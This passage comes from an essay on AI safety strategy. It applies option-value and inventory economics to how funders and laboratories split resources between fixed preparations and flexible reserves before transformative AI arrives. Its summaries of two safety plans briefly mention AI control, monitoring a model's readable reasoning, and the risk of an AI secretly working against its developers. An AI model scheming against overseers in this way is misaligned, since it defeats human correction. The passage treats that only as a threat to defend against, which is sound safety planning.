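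Critics add that early work can be worse than useless, because today's experiments use weak stand-ins for the systems that matter and researchers may trust the results too much. They could then enter the window confident in the wrong method, or fail to notice a fatal problem. Defenders reply that the exact numbers matter less than the reusable software, a rough idea of which technique to try first, and knowledge of who is good at what. Much of this is easy to redirect, so a fixed project can create flexible capacity even when its findings don't last.

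Another comment on *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggested concentrating early effort on oversight methods that make AI research safe to use, on problems that AI will struggle to speed up, such as policy, and on problems that a few years of human work could turn into ones AI can speed up.

### Why reserves need fixed work

A reserve is of little use if nobody can spend it well. Cotra said in the interview with 80,000 Hours that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid human salaries, and suggested that in a few years most of it should perhaps buy AI labour. She worried about a case in which AI becomes excellent at mathematics and technical safety research but remains poor at judging grants. A team of about 45 people would then have to direct billions of dollars with little help from AI.

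Cotra suggested modest preparations. A foundation can repeatedly test whether AI can do its grantees' work, track its spending on AI labour separately, and check whether AI labour's share of total spending is rising as fast as it should. None of this takes much money, but it takes time that a foundation may not have once the window opens.

Fixed work like this reduces the conversion loss, the share of value lost when people turn flexible capacity into useful work at short notice. Suppose a foundation holds $100 million and would lose 60% of the value by spending it in a hurry. It would then get $40 million worth of work. If it first spends $10 million on trained staff, draft contracts and a list of tested projects, which cuts the loss to 30%, the remaining $90 million buys $63 million worth. The early spending pays for itself if it brings the loss below about 56%. These figures are invented,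 but they show why even a planner who strongly favours flexibility should do some fixed work.

Compute needs similar support. Cotra suggested that a funder could own AI chips, rent them out in normal times and switch them to safety work during the window. The funder would also need an agreement with an AI company to run its latest models on those chips, which might otherwise be limited to outdated models.

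Fixed preparations need flexible capacity. A response plan is of little use without a budget, and a monitoring tool needs engineers who can adapt it to a model nobody foresaw. But sometimes one replaces the other. For example, a laboratory with a working monitor does not need to reserve money to build one.

Early action can also strengthen later action. *Slowing AI* argues that policies to slow dangerous AI now would mostly make similar policies more likely in future. A leading laboratory's head start is different, because the laboratory can't give up the same lead time both now and in the window.

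### Two detailed plans and the windows they assume

Detailed plans have to assume something about the window, and two from January 2025 state their assumptions. Clymer's plan is for Magma, an imaginary company that is within a few months of the leading AI developers and cares only about reducing extreme risks. The plan assumes that AI can automate AI research by early 2028 at the latest, and that vastly superhuman AI could follow within a year.

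Magma develops AI at nearly full speed and puts most of its safety resources into preparation until AI makes its AI software research more than three times faster. Clymer ranked preparations by how much safety they add for the resources they use, how useful they are to other developers, and how much they gain from an early start. The top priorities were raising awareness of the risks, preparing to get safety research from AI, and preparing extreme security. Defences against other developers' dangerous AI gained less from an early start, because the AI systems capable of providing them could probably do much of the adaptation themselves.

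Security features in chips have long lead times because chip makers have to add and aggressively test them. Clymer also proposed research on how to add extreme security to existing systems quickly, because the political will to require it may appear less than two years before AI becomes extremely dangerous. This research is a fixed preparation, but it would shorten the lead time of a later response.

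In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research assumes that AI can replace a top researcher at a leading AI company by 2027 and that the company will accept a delay of at most three months. He also assumes no major breakthroughs in alignment, no big change in how AI works, and no major new legislation or treaties. His two minimum goals are to prevent theft of the model and to ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research does not succeed in secretly working against its developers.

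Part of Hobbhahn's plan is flexible. If models continue to reason in text that people can read and that reflects their real reasons, the main defence is to monitor that text. Otherwise, it is control, which means restricting what an AI can do on the assumption that it is hostile. Hobbhahn wanted companies to develop both, with one as a backup for the other. In real-options terms, the cost of developing the backup is the premium for being able to switch.

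Other parts of Hobbhahn's plan depend heavily on the assumed dates. Hobbhahn thought companies probably could not fully meet the strictest security recommendations within two or three years, so they would have to choose among them. Hobbhahn also gave lower priority to fundamental research on how AI models work internally, because it was too risky a bet with so little time. That choice would be hard to defend for a window that opens in the late 2030s.

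A commenter pointed out that the plan omits work that could make the US government more likely to act, such as demonstrations of dangerous abilities and ready-made proposals for officials. A planner who thinks government action is plausible would give this work a much larger share.

Both plans give high priority to security, better evaluations and control. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they assume nearly the same window and Hobbhahn thanked Clymer for comments.

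## Calculating what flexibility is worth

Clymer and Hobbhahn could write detailed plans because they assumed a particular window. A planner who is less sure can pay extra to keep the choice of plan open until the length of the window is clearer. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much better the later choice would be. The method for calculating this goes back to Arrow and Fisher's paper on wild land.

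### The value of expecting to learn

Fisher later set out the argument in its simplest form. An owner of wild land chooses in each of two periods whether to develop it or preserve it, and development is permanent. In the second period the land will be worth *D* if developed and *P* if still wild, but the owner doesn't know either value in the first period.

An owner who develops at once can expect the average value of *D*. Later news makes no difference, because there is nothing left to decide. An owner who preserves the land can choose again. If the owner will know *D* and *P* by then, the expected value of the land in the second period is

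E[max(*D*, *P*)]

where max picks the larger figure and E averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The owner takes the better use in each outcome. If no news will arrive, the owner can only compare the two averages and take the use with the higher one, which gives

max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

Quasi-option value is the value of staying flexible when the decision-maker will learn more, minus its value when they will not. It cannot be negative, because the decision-maker can ignore new information. It is zero if the same choice is better in every outcome, because new information then never changes the decision.

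Quasi-option value is easier to calculate when development looks better on average. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, multiplied the chance that the owner would later want to undo the development by the size of the loss in that case. If there is a 30% chance that preservation will turn out better by 10, quasi-option value is 3, before discounting for time. Graham-Tomasi compared this amount to a tax because the owner should develop at once only if the first-period gain from doing so is larger.

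Claude Henry showed in a 1974 paper that someone who expects more information before a later choice should take a less irreversible position today. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for it in an experiment where people first chose a portfolio and later made an investment decision.

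According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The case for staying flexible can also disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces new information. Charlier studied such decisions in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, using the release of genetically modified organisms as the example. A laboratory could be in a similar position if it can learn to judge the window only by building evaluation tools now.

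### Why waiting can be worth less than the news it brings

Quasi-option value leaves out what is lost by waiting. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) illustrates this with a project that costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Starting today is worth 1 on average. Waiting reveals whether the project will pay, but a delayed benefit is worth only a fraction β of the same benefit today.

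If the owner waits and learns nothing, they will start the project anyway, for an expected value of β. If they learn whether the project will be profitable, they will start it only if it will be, which raises the expected value to 1.5β. Quasi-option value is the difference, 0.5β, which is positive however much delay reduces the project's value. But starting today has an expected value of 1, so waiting is better only if β is above two thirds. If β is 0.6, for example, quasi-option value is 0.3, but waiting yields only 0.9.

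The net value of waiting is the sum of two parts:

(value of waiting with learning − value of waiting without learning) + (value of waiting without learning − value of committing now)

The first bracket is quasi-option value. The second is the effect of postponement alone, and it is often negative.

Fisher's proof that quasi-option value equals Dixit and Pindyck's option value overlooks owners who would develop at once if they expected no news. Fisher compared the owner's best choice with learning to the best choice without it, and cancelled the terms that appeared on both sides. The terms cancel only if the owner would wait in both cases, and many owners would not wait without the prospect of news. In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, Mensink and Requate (2005) pointed out flaws in the proof and split Dixit and Pindyck's measure into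 a part due to new information and a part due to postponement alone.

The terminology is still inconsistent. The OECD chapter uses "quasi-option value" to mean the net gain over the best choice available today, but Fisher and Traeger do not use the term that way.

### A plan for a short window and a plan for a long one

Suppose short and long windows are equally likely, and a laboratory can prepare a plan for either. The table gives the value of each course of action in invented units of safety benefit.

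| Course of action | Short window | Long window | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the short-window plan now | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Build the long-window plan now | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| Choose after seeing the length | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| The same, with a 20% conversion loss | 8 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| The same, with a quarter of windows also misread | 6.4 | 9.2 | 7.8 |

The best fixed plan is the one for the long window, worth 8 on average. A laboratory that could see the window's length first and then carry out the right plan in full would get 12. Flexibility is therefore worth at most 4, and the laboratory should give up no more than that as a premium. Graham-Tomasi's shortcut gives the same figure, because the long-window plan is wrong half the time and then yields 8 less than the right plan.

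A 20% conversion loss from working at short notice reduces the value of the flexible course from 12 to 9.6. Its advantage over the fixed plan falls by 60%, from 4 to 1.6, because the loss applies to the full 12.

The laboratory may also misjudge the window's length and carry out the wrong plan. If that happens a quarter of the time, the flexible course is worth 7.8. The laboratory would then do better to build the long-window plan now, so no premium for flexibility is justified.

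Quasi-option value is still positive in this last case. A laboratory that waited and learned nothing would carry out the long-window plan with a 20% loss and get 6.4. Its imperfect reading of the window raises this to 7.8, so quasi-option value is 1.4. But postponement alone lowers the value from 8 to 6.4, a loss of 1.6, so the net value of waiting is −0.2. If the laboratory never misread the window, quasi-option value would be 3.2 and the net value 1.6.

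*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. The distinction matters in the example, where news that is wrong a quarter of the time is worth 1.4 to a laboratory that must wait but nothing to one that can still commit, because committing yields 8 without any news.

If the laboratory reads every window correctly, the flexible course matches the fixed plan at a conversion loss of one third. With a 20% conversion loss, the two are equal when the laboratory misreads about 22% of windows. A laboratory that has a 20% conversion loss and misreads a quarter of windows therefore does better with the fixed plan, but either of two improvements would reverse that. Cutting the misreading to an eighth raises the value of the flexible course to 8.7, and halving the conversion loss raises it to almost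 8.8. Without either improvement, the laboratory would build the long-window plan and get 8, so the first is worth at most 0.7 to it and the second a little under 0.8.

Each improvement makes the other more valuable. Perfect reading adds 1.8 when the conversion loss is 20% and 2.25 when there is none. The general reason, given in *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993), is that people in an inflexible position can make less use of information.

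### How large a reserve to hold

The example offers a choice between committing everything and committing nothing. Most planners can divide their resources, and each additional unit of a preparation usually adds less than the one before. Graham-Tomasi's 1985 paper proves that with such diminishing returns, an owner who expects to learn develops less land in the first period than one who doesn't, but may still develop some. Planners in this position have to decide how much to hold in reserve.

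Operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations, has a standard rule for this, called the newsvendor rule. It is named after a newspaper seller who must decide in the morning how many copies to stock and can't sell the leftovers the next day. Francis Edgeworth worked on a version in 1888 about how much cash a bank should keep for withdrawals.

Each additional unit of stock will either be needed or sit idle. The seller should keep adding units as long as the chance that the next one is needed, multiplied by the cost of lacking it, is greater than the chance that it sits idle, multiplied by the cost of an idle unit. The two sides balance when the chance that the stock covers the whole need equals

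shortage cost / (shortage cost + idle cost)

If a missing unit costs four times as much as an idle one, this ratio is 4/5, and the seller should stock enough to meet the need in 80% of cases.

Suppose a foundation keeps engineers on standby for the window and thinks it could need any number from 0 to 100, all equally likely. Each missing engineer costs 4 and each idle one costs 1. The newsvendor rule gives 80 engineers, at an average combined cost of 40 from shortages and idleness. Keeping 50, the average need, would cost 62.5 on average. Keeping 100 would prevent shortages but cost 50 on average.

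Unlike a newspaper seller, who restocks every morning, the foundation has to pay its engineers until the window opens, so the cost of an idle engineer depends on the hazard rate. Suppose each engineer costs 0.5 a year to keep and is worth 5 in the window if needed. With a constant hazard rate of 0.5 a year, the average wait is two years and keeping an engineer costs 1 in total. Being one engineer short then costs 4, the benefit of 5 minus the 1 saved, so the foundation should keep enough engineers to cover the 80th percentile of demand. At a rate of 0.2, the average wait is five years and keeping an engineer costs 2.5, so the foundation should cover only the 50th percentile. At 0.1, the average wait is ten years and keeping an engineer costs 5, the most the engineer could be worth, so the foundation should keep none on standby.

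This changes a good deal if the engineers do useful work in the meantime. If their ordinary work covers 80% of their cost, keeping one for five years costs only 0.5, and the foundation should hold the 90th percentile even at a hazard rate of 0.2.

### Dividing work between an early batch and a late one

Clothing manufacturers have a similar problem every year. Long lead times and a short selling season force them to make most of their stock before they know what will sell. Some manufacturers pay to shorten their lead times so that they can make part of the stock after seeing early orders. Fisher and Raman (1996), in *Reducing the Cost of Demand Uncertainty Through Accurate Response to Early Sales*, worked out how to divide production between the two batches and applied the method at a skiwear firm. (This is Marshall Fisher, not the Anthony Fisher who worked on quasi-option value.)

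In slides with the same title, Li describes the model. The firm, Sport Obermeyer, chooses a first batch of each product, sees the early orders, revises its forecasts and then chooses a second batch, within the limits of its factories. If early orders for a product are below a threshold, the firm makes no more of it; otherwise, it tops up the stock to the newsvendor quantity for the revised forecast. Sport Obermeyer committed 40% of production in the first batch.

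Fisher and Raman found that their method cut costs by enough to raise profits by 60% compared with the firm's existing, informal way of responding to early orders, and to roughly quadruple them compared with no late response. This implies that the informal response had already raised profits to about two and a half times the level with no late response. A fairly crude late response therefore captured about half of the available gain.

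For a funder, this is evidence that a mixture of early and late work can do much better than early work alone, even if the late part is far from perfectly planned. But a funder can't assume the gain would be the same size. Fisher and Raman's model includes the cost of making too much or too little, but not the cost of shortening lead times. Sport Obermeyer's early orders were also a direct sample of the demand it wanted to predict, and the firm could use the previous season to check how closely early and total demand matched, while a funder has no previous window to check against.

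### The inputs that are hardest to estimate

The next table starts from the two-plan example with a 20% conversion loss and no misreading. Each row changes one thing.

| Change | Flexible course | Best fixed plan | Gain from flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 8 | 1.6 |
| A tenth of windows misread | 8.9 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Conversion loss of 40% | 7.2 | 8 | −0.8 |
| Conversion loss of 60% in short windows only | 7.6 | 8 | −0.4 |
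| 30% chance of a short window | 10.2 | 10.4 | −0.2 |
| 80% chance of a short window | 8.6 | 8.8 | −0.2 |
| Long-window plan worth 6 in a short window | 9.6 | 10 | −0.4 |

The rate of misreading is probably the hardest of these to estimate, because nobody has a record of past windows and how they were judged. A foundation can get some evidence about its conversion loss by timing how fast it can turn a small sum into good research. It should estimate the loss separately for short windows, when there is least time to hire and plan. In the table, a 60% loss in short windows makes the flexible course worse than the fixed plan, even though the results in long windows are unchanged.

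With a 20% conversion loss and no misreading, flexibility is worth having only if the chance of a short window is between about 32% and 78%. Outside that range, the planner is confident enough to commit to one plan. If a short window means less than a year, Lifland's December 2025 forecast of 30% is just below the range, so a small increase would reverse the decision. Planners who can't agree on a probability need a method that doesn't depend on one.

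The planner can compare plans without a unit for safety benefit, which nobody has. Multiplying every figure in the example by ten would leave the choice unchanged, so the planner only needs to judge how many times better one result is than another. The choice depends most on how badly each fixed plan does in the wrong window. If the long-window plan were worth 6 rather than 2 in a short window, there would be no reason to give up any benefit for flexibility. A planner may therefore gain more from making a fixed plan less specialised than from holding a larger reserve.

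Estimates from other fields vary too much to borrow. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. It also describes a survey of 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, in which Corrigan and colleagues (2008) found that the cost of giving up the chance to learn came to more than 75% of what respondents would pay for the improvements on average.

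The difficult inputs for sizing a reserve are the distribution of need and the shortage cost. Sport Obermeyer asked several people for separate sales forecasts, and the uncertainty it predicted for each product correlated well with the actual forecast errors. A foundation could also collect separate estimates, though it couldn't test them against past results.

The loss from a shortage matters most when need has a long upper tail. Suppose need follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 20 engineers and a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale. If the loss from lacking an engineer is four times the loss from having an idle one, the foundation should hold 46. If the ratio is nine, it should hold 72, and if the ratio is 99, about 205. The ratio should use the loss from lacking one more engineer, which is the harm that this engineer would probably have prevented. That may be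 a small part of the total harm from a catastrophe, so the belief that a shortage could contribute to one doesn't by itself justify a very high ratio.

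## Deciding when to stop waiting and commit

A laboratory that keeps two plans open eventually has to choose between them. If it waits, it may learn which plan is better, but the window may open before it has built either. It should wait as long as what it expects to learn is worth more than what it expects to lose by waiting, including what it would lose if the window opened first, weighted by the chance of that happening.

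In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1983) weighed the extra returns a firm earns by committing early against the information it gains by waiting. Under the rule in his 1980 working paper, a firm should commit only if waiting another period would cost more than the expected loss from committing now. That loss is the chance that the next period's news reveals a mistake, multiplied by the mistake's expected size. The size of the mistake is what the firm would then pay to undo its choice.

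### Wait, build a base or commit

Suppose a laboratory can build plan A or plan B, and plan A is right with probability 0.6. In invented units, having the right plan when the window opens is worth 100, having the wrong plan is worth 20, and having no plan is worth 10. Committing to plan A now is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20, or 68.

A year's wait will reveal which plan is right, but the window may open during that year. If *p* is the chance that it does, waiting is worth

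100 × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *p* = 100 − 90*p*

Bernanke's comparison gives the same answer. There is a 40% chance that the news will show plan A to be a mistake, which would lose 80, so the news is worth 32. The delay loses 90*p*, so waiting is better if *p* is below 32/90, or about 36%.

The laboratory has a third choice. For a cost of 5, it can build a flexible base, such as a small team with software and computer access that either plan could use. If the window opens early, the base raises the outcome from 10 to 40. Building the base and waiting is worth

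100 × (1 − *p*) + 40 × *p* − 5 = 95 − 60*p*

The best choice now depends on which of three regions *p* falls in:

- Below 1/6, or about 17%, the laboratory should wait without a base.
- Between 1/6 and 45%, it should build the base and wait.
- Above 45%, it should commit to plan A.

The base adds 30 if the window opens early, so it is worth having once the chance of an early opening exceeds 1/6. It also makes waiting worthwhile when *p* is between 36% and 45%, a range in which a laboratory without a base should commit.

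If plan A were right with probability 0.9, committing would be worth 92. The laboratory should then wait only if *p* is below about 9%, and the middle region would disappear because the base would never be the best choice.

### Where the forecasts fall

A constant hazard rate *h* gives a yearly chance *p* of 1 − exp(−*h*). The table applies this formula to the window-opening rates from the earlier section on forecasts. Ord's rate assumes a window of a year and a half, and the November rate of 0.6 is a minimum.

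| Forecast | Chance of opening within a year | Wait | Build the base and wait | Commit now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2026 | 6% | 94.4 | 91.3 | 68 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 18% | 83.7 | 84.1 | 68 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 25% | 77.3 | 79.9 | 68 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 42% | 61.9 | 69.6 | 68 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 45% | 59.4 | 67.9 | 68 |

Waiting is best under Ord's forecast, and building the base is best under all three August forecasts. At the November rate, committing and building the base are almost equally good, and at any higher rate committing is better. Lifland's view moved from one edge of the middle region to the other in less than three months. If a funder gives equal weight to Ord's forecast and the November one, the chance is 26% and building the base is best.

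A plan may still be useful if it is ready at any time before the window closes. In that case, *p* is the chance that the window closes within the year, which is about 4% for Ord and between 33% and 59% for the AI Futures Project in November.

These results are biased toward waiting because they assume the laboratory learns the right answer for certain after one year. If the news is wrong a quarter of the time, a laboratory that follows it will average 80 instead of 100, and committing at once becomes the best choice whenever *p* is above 17.5%. This would be the case under every forecast in the table except Ord's. A 20% conversion loss on work that starts after the wait has the same effect. If the news is reliable but takes two years to arrive, the boundaries fall from 17% and 45% a year to about 9% and 26%.

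The value of waiting also depends on what the laboratory is waiting to learn. In the essay for Forethought, Ord argued that uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is very unlikely to be resolved until the events are upon us, when only "the most knee-jerk responses" will still be possible. If plan A suits a short window and plan B a long one, the laboratory may therefore learn almost nothing about which to choose by waiting a year. Waiting without learning is worth 68 − 58*p*, which is never more than the value of committing immediately. The laboratory could learn much more in a year if the plans differ in their technical methods, because researchers can test those on current models.

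### The bad news principle

In the example, waiting helps only if plan A turns out to be wrong. If the news supports plan A, the laboratory builds what it would have built anyway. Bernanke proved more generally that only the possibility of news that would make an investor regret committing counts in favour of waiting. This result, now known as the bad news principle, holds even for investors who enjoy taking risks.

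A high expected return is therefore not enough to justify committing. Bernanke's example is a country that imports energy and faces a new cartel of exporters. Investors can build machinery that uses a lot of energy, which will be very profitable if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machinery, which will do better if it lasts. Both kinds earn a positive return and idle money earns none, yet investors may build neither while they wait to see whether the cartel lasts. Each year the cartel survives makes it look more permanent, until all the investors commit to energy-saving machinery.

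Higher returns can even cause such a pause. In Bernanke's model, suppose the return on energy-saving machinery rises a hundredfold, while the return on energy-hungry machinery rises a thousandfold without a cartel but only tenfold with one. Current investment would probably fall to zero, because choosing the wrong machinery would be a much larger mistake. For the same reason, a funder with two good plans could be right to hold back.

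However, the principle assumes that the loss from delay is the same no matter how good the project turns out to be. In Bernanke's model, that loss is a rise in the cost of building. In the preparation problem, a laboratory that delays can lose everything it would have gained from being ready, so the decision to wait depends on good outcomes too.

Suppose plan A were worth 200 when it is right, with the other figures unchanged. If the window could not open during the year, the gain from waiting would still be 32, as the bad news principle implies. But the laboratory now loses 150 instead of 90 if the window opens early. Without a base, it should therefore commit once *p* exceeds 21%, instead of 36%. A very good possible outcome is thus a reason to commit sooner when the window might open before the wait ends.

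### A threshold for news that arrives gradually

A laboratory often gets news about a preparation in small pieces, with no single date on which it learns the answer. McDonald and Siegel modelled this case with a project that costs a fixed amount *F* and would be worth *V* if started today. *V* changes at random, rather like a share price, so a firm can wait for it to reach some target *C* before committing.

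A higher target means a larger profit, *C* − *F*, but usually a longer wait. A payment of 1 that arrives when the value first reaches *C* is worth (*V*/*C*)^*b* today. The best target is the one that maximises (*C* − *F*) × (*V*/*C*)^*b*, which gives the rule

commit when *V* reaches *b*/(*b* − 1) × *F*

The number *b* is the solution greater than 1 of

½ × σ² × *b* × (*b* − 1) + α × *b* = *r*

where α is the expected growth rate of the project's value (its drift), σ is its volatility and *r* is the discount rate. With no drift, this becomes

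*b* = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/σ²)

McDonald and Siegel also allowed the opportunity to disappear without warning. If it disappears at a constant hazard rate *h*, its chance of lasting *t* years is exp(−*h* × *t*). Multiplying this by the discount factor, exp(−*r* × *t*), gives exp(−(*r* + *h*) × *t*), so the same formulas apply with the discount rate *r* replaced by *r* + *h*.

The table uses zero drift, a 4% discount rate and 20% volatility, which is about that of the stock market. The last column shows what the option to commit later is worth when the project's value equals its cost.

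| Hazard rate per year | *b* | Commit when value reaches | Option value at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.00 times cost | 25% of cost |
| 0.08 | 3 | 1.50 times cost | 15% of cost |
| 0.20 | 4 | 1.33 times cost | 11% of cost |
| 0.36 | 5 | 1.25 times cost | 8% of cost |

With the same settings, the multiple is about 1.55 at the rate of 0.064 derived from Ord's forecast and 1.19 at the November rate of 0.6. A funder who expects an early window should therefore require a much smaller margin before committing, though not zero.

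Rules of thumb from financial markets can mislead here. McDonald and Siegel point out that, in the standard theory, the risk of a company's complete ruin makes an option to buy its shares more valuable, because the shares must grow faster in the meantime to compensate investors. The possibility that the window will open need not make a safety project's value grow faster, so this risk lowers the value of waiting.

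An opportunity that shrinks steadily also justifies committing earlier. With a volatility of about 14% and a discount rate of 2%, McDonald and Siegel's multiple is 2 if the project's expected value is constant, about 1.2 if the value is expected to fall by 5% a year, and 1.04 if it is expected to fall by 25%. A chance to influence a regulation that officials are already drafting might shrink that quickly.

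All these multiples hold the project's value fixed while the hazard rate changes. That is reasonable for a preparation that is useful as soon as someone pays for it. But a higher hazard rate lowers the value of a preparation with a long lead time, because the window is more likely to open before the preparation is ready.

Suppose a preparation would be worth twice its cost if it were certain to be ready in time. At a hazard rate of 0.36, the threshold for committing is 1.25 times the cost. With a lead time of one year, the preparation has a 70% chance of being ready and is worth 1.4 times its cost, so the funder should commit. With a lead time of two years, it is worth slightly less than its cost, so the funder should not start it. Its value falls to the threshold at a lead time of just under sixteen months. A rising hazard rate is therefore a reason to start short projects sooner and to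 give up on long ones.

### When preparations take years to build

With a constant hazard rate, a long lead time is no reason to start sooner when choosing between plans A and B without a base. A year's delay multiplies the chance of being ready by 1 − *p* whether the chosen plan takes one year to build or five, so the boundary stays at 36%.

If the hazard rate changes over time, the funder should use the rate for the extra year that delay adds before the project is ready. For a three-year project, a one-year delay moves completion from the end of the third year to the end of the fourth, so the fourth year's rate applies. Ord's forecast implies that the hazard rate of the window closing almost doubles after three years, which makes delay riskier for that project than for one that is ready immediately. Lifland's August forecast implies a much lower rate after January 2030, which makes delay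 less risky.

When news arrives during construction, long lead times can also make uncertainty a reason to start sooner. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed this in 1996 with a model of a firm that can enter a market where the price fluctuates. A firm that can start production instantly loses little by waiting for the price to rise, but one that needs years to set up will miss the profits while it builds. If it starts early, it will be ready if the price rises and can leave the market if the price falls. Greater uncertainty means the price could rise higher, which increases the possible gain from starting early.

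A lead time does lower the price at which a firm should enter an uncertain market, but by less than Bar-Ilan and Strange reported. Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, found a technical error in all their numerical results, which they already knew about, and recalculated them. With a volatility of 20%, a firm that can produce instantly should enter at a price of 1.405, compared with 1.025 if the future price were certain. With a six-year lead time it should enter at 1.145, so the lead time removes about two thirds of the extra margin that uncertainty adds.

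In Sødal's corrected figures for a six-year lead time, more uncertainty lowers the entry price over a wide range, but never below the price under certainty. At the moderate uncertainty where Bar-Ilan and Strange had calculated their lowest entry price, a firm would enter earlier than under certainty only if its lead time were more than twelve years. Sødal thought such a long lead time unlikely for a project that costs only as much as a year's production. For most AI preparations, then, a long lead time weakens the case for waiting but does not by itself reverse it.

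Later models show when the effect is strongest. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, solved a modified version of the model exactly. With a short lead time, more uncertainty always discourages investment. With a long enough lead time, more uncertainty encourages investment up to a point and then discourages it, and that point rises as the lead time grows. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, found that longer lead times and greater uncertainty stop being reasons to delay if the project is reversible enough or grows fast enough. In *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, where the firm also chooses its plant's size, uncertainty can lead it to start slightly earlier but build a smaller plant.

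Much of the advantage of starting early comes from being able to abandon a project before it is finished. *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay* treats this ability as a separate option with its own value.

A hypothetical example shows how lead time can reverse the decision. A laboratory is considering a test facility that costs 20. The facility will have no use in the first year because the AI systems it would test don't exist yet. For the two years after that, running it will be worth either 40 a year or −20 a year, with equal probability, and the laboratory will learn which at the end of the first year. If the value is −20, the laboratory will leave the facility idle.

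| Lead time | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 |
| One year | 20 | 10 |

With no lead time, waiting avoids the cost of a useless facility and loses nothing. With a lead time of one year, a laboratory that waits gets one useful year from the facility instead of two. If the two possible values were 60 and −40, which have the same average, building now would be worth 40 and waiting 20. This greater uncertainty would double the advantage of building now.

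### When only action produces information

The calculations so far assume that news arrives whether or not the laboratory does anything. Suppose instead that waiting a year reveals nothing about plans A and B, but a small trial costing 8 would show which is right. Running the trial is worth 92 − 90*p*, which is better than committing to plan A if *p* is below about 27%. If the trial's staff and software can also serve as the flexible base, the trial is worth 92 − 60*p*, and the limit rises to 40%.

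*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) makes a similar case for small trials when businesses adopt AI. It models a firm that can deploy AI fully now, run a pilot or wait. The firm expects AI to be better at the second of the model's two dates, but does not know by how much. Its profit is proportional to the quality of the AI multiplied by the firm's ability to use it.

Full deployment has a large, unrecoverable cost. It earns profits immediately, but the deployed system captures only part of any later improvement in AI. A pilot costs less and earns nothing at first, but it increases the firm's ability by a known amount. A firm that pilots or waits sees the new AI before deciding whether to deploy. The firm is indifferent to risk, can afford any of the choices and has no competitors.

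In this model, greater uncertainty about future AI makes waiting and piloting more valuable, because the firm can decline to deploy if progress disappoints. Greater uncertainty does not change the value of deploying now if the average forecast stays the same. A pilot is better than waiting only if the ability it builds adds more to the value of the later decision than the pilot costs. The firm has more reason to deploy now if it gains ability through full deployment, and more reason to pilot first if it gains ability in a pilot.

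Tewari also found that faster expected progress can be a reason to delay full deployment, even though it makes AI more valuable. In the illustrative figures, AI quality is 1 today and is expected to be 1.8 at the second date. If an early system captures only 20% of the improvement, deploying is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and piloting 0.117. If it captures 80%, deploying is worth 0.358 and is the best choice.

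By Tewari's formula, the firm should deploy now if its system would capture more than about 48% of the improvement. If the expected quality rises to 2.4, the required share rises to about 73%. By analogy, a laboratory that expects rapid progress should be reluctant to build a complete evaluation tool for today's models unless most of it will work on later ones. It should be more willing to build a small version that teaches its staff skills they can use on any model.

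This result is theoretical, and Tewari, who works for an AI investment firm, chose the figures to illustrate the different regions. It also leaves out the deadline. If later deployment is worthless when the window opens before the second date, then at an expected quality of 1.8 the pilot is better than waiting only if the chance of the window opening that early is below about 46%. Competition can also shorten the wait, and Tewari represents it only as a fixed cost of delay. But competition can discourage investment too. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a research race in which results arrive with a lag. The risk of being beaten by a rival then counts against investing, and unless the lag is short, investors stop investing from time to time.

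Tewari's pilot increases ability by a certain amount but provides no information about whether the project is a good idea. Real pilots often increase ability and provide that information, which is a further reason to run them. But a polished demonstration that works with only one model may do neither, and Tewari's rule would justify spending very little on it.

A large preparation can often begin in the same way, with a small first stage. Suppose a two-year project can start with a six-month stage that costs a tenth of the total. Whether or not the laboratory starts now, it will learn in six months whether the project is worth finishing, and the odds are even that it is. Completing the first stage in that time would leave eighteen months of work instead of the full two years.

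At a hazard rate of 0.2, starting the first stage now is better than waiting if the finished project would be worth more than about 1.7 times its total cost. By starting now, the laboratory risks a tenth of the budget to be ready six months sooner. The case for starting would be even stronger if carrying out the first stage were the only way to learn whether the project is worth finishing.

Each stage preserves the option only if the laboratory is willing to stop. Tewari warns that a pilot can become a permanent expense if nobody has decided which results would lead to full deployment and which would end the pilot.

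## Choosing a mix that holds up across short and long windows

The rules for committing depend on a probability that forecasters disagree about. At Ord's hazard rate a laboratory should wait, while at the November rate it has at least as much reason to commit to a plan as to wait. If a foundation's trustees are split between these views and neither side can persuade the other, they have to pass one budget under deep uncertainty, meaning they cannot agree on probabilities or on the right model.

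### Ten units and three rules

Suppose a foundation has ten units of resources. It puts *x* units into fixed preparation and the other *y* into flexible capacity. How ready it is when the window opens depends on the window's length:

- In a short window, readiness is *x* + 0.2*y*.
- In a medium window, it is 0.8*x* + *y*.
- In a long window, it is 0.5*x* + 2*y*.

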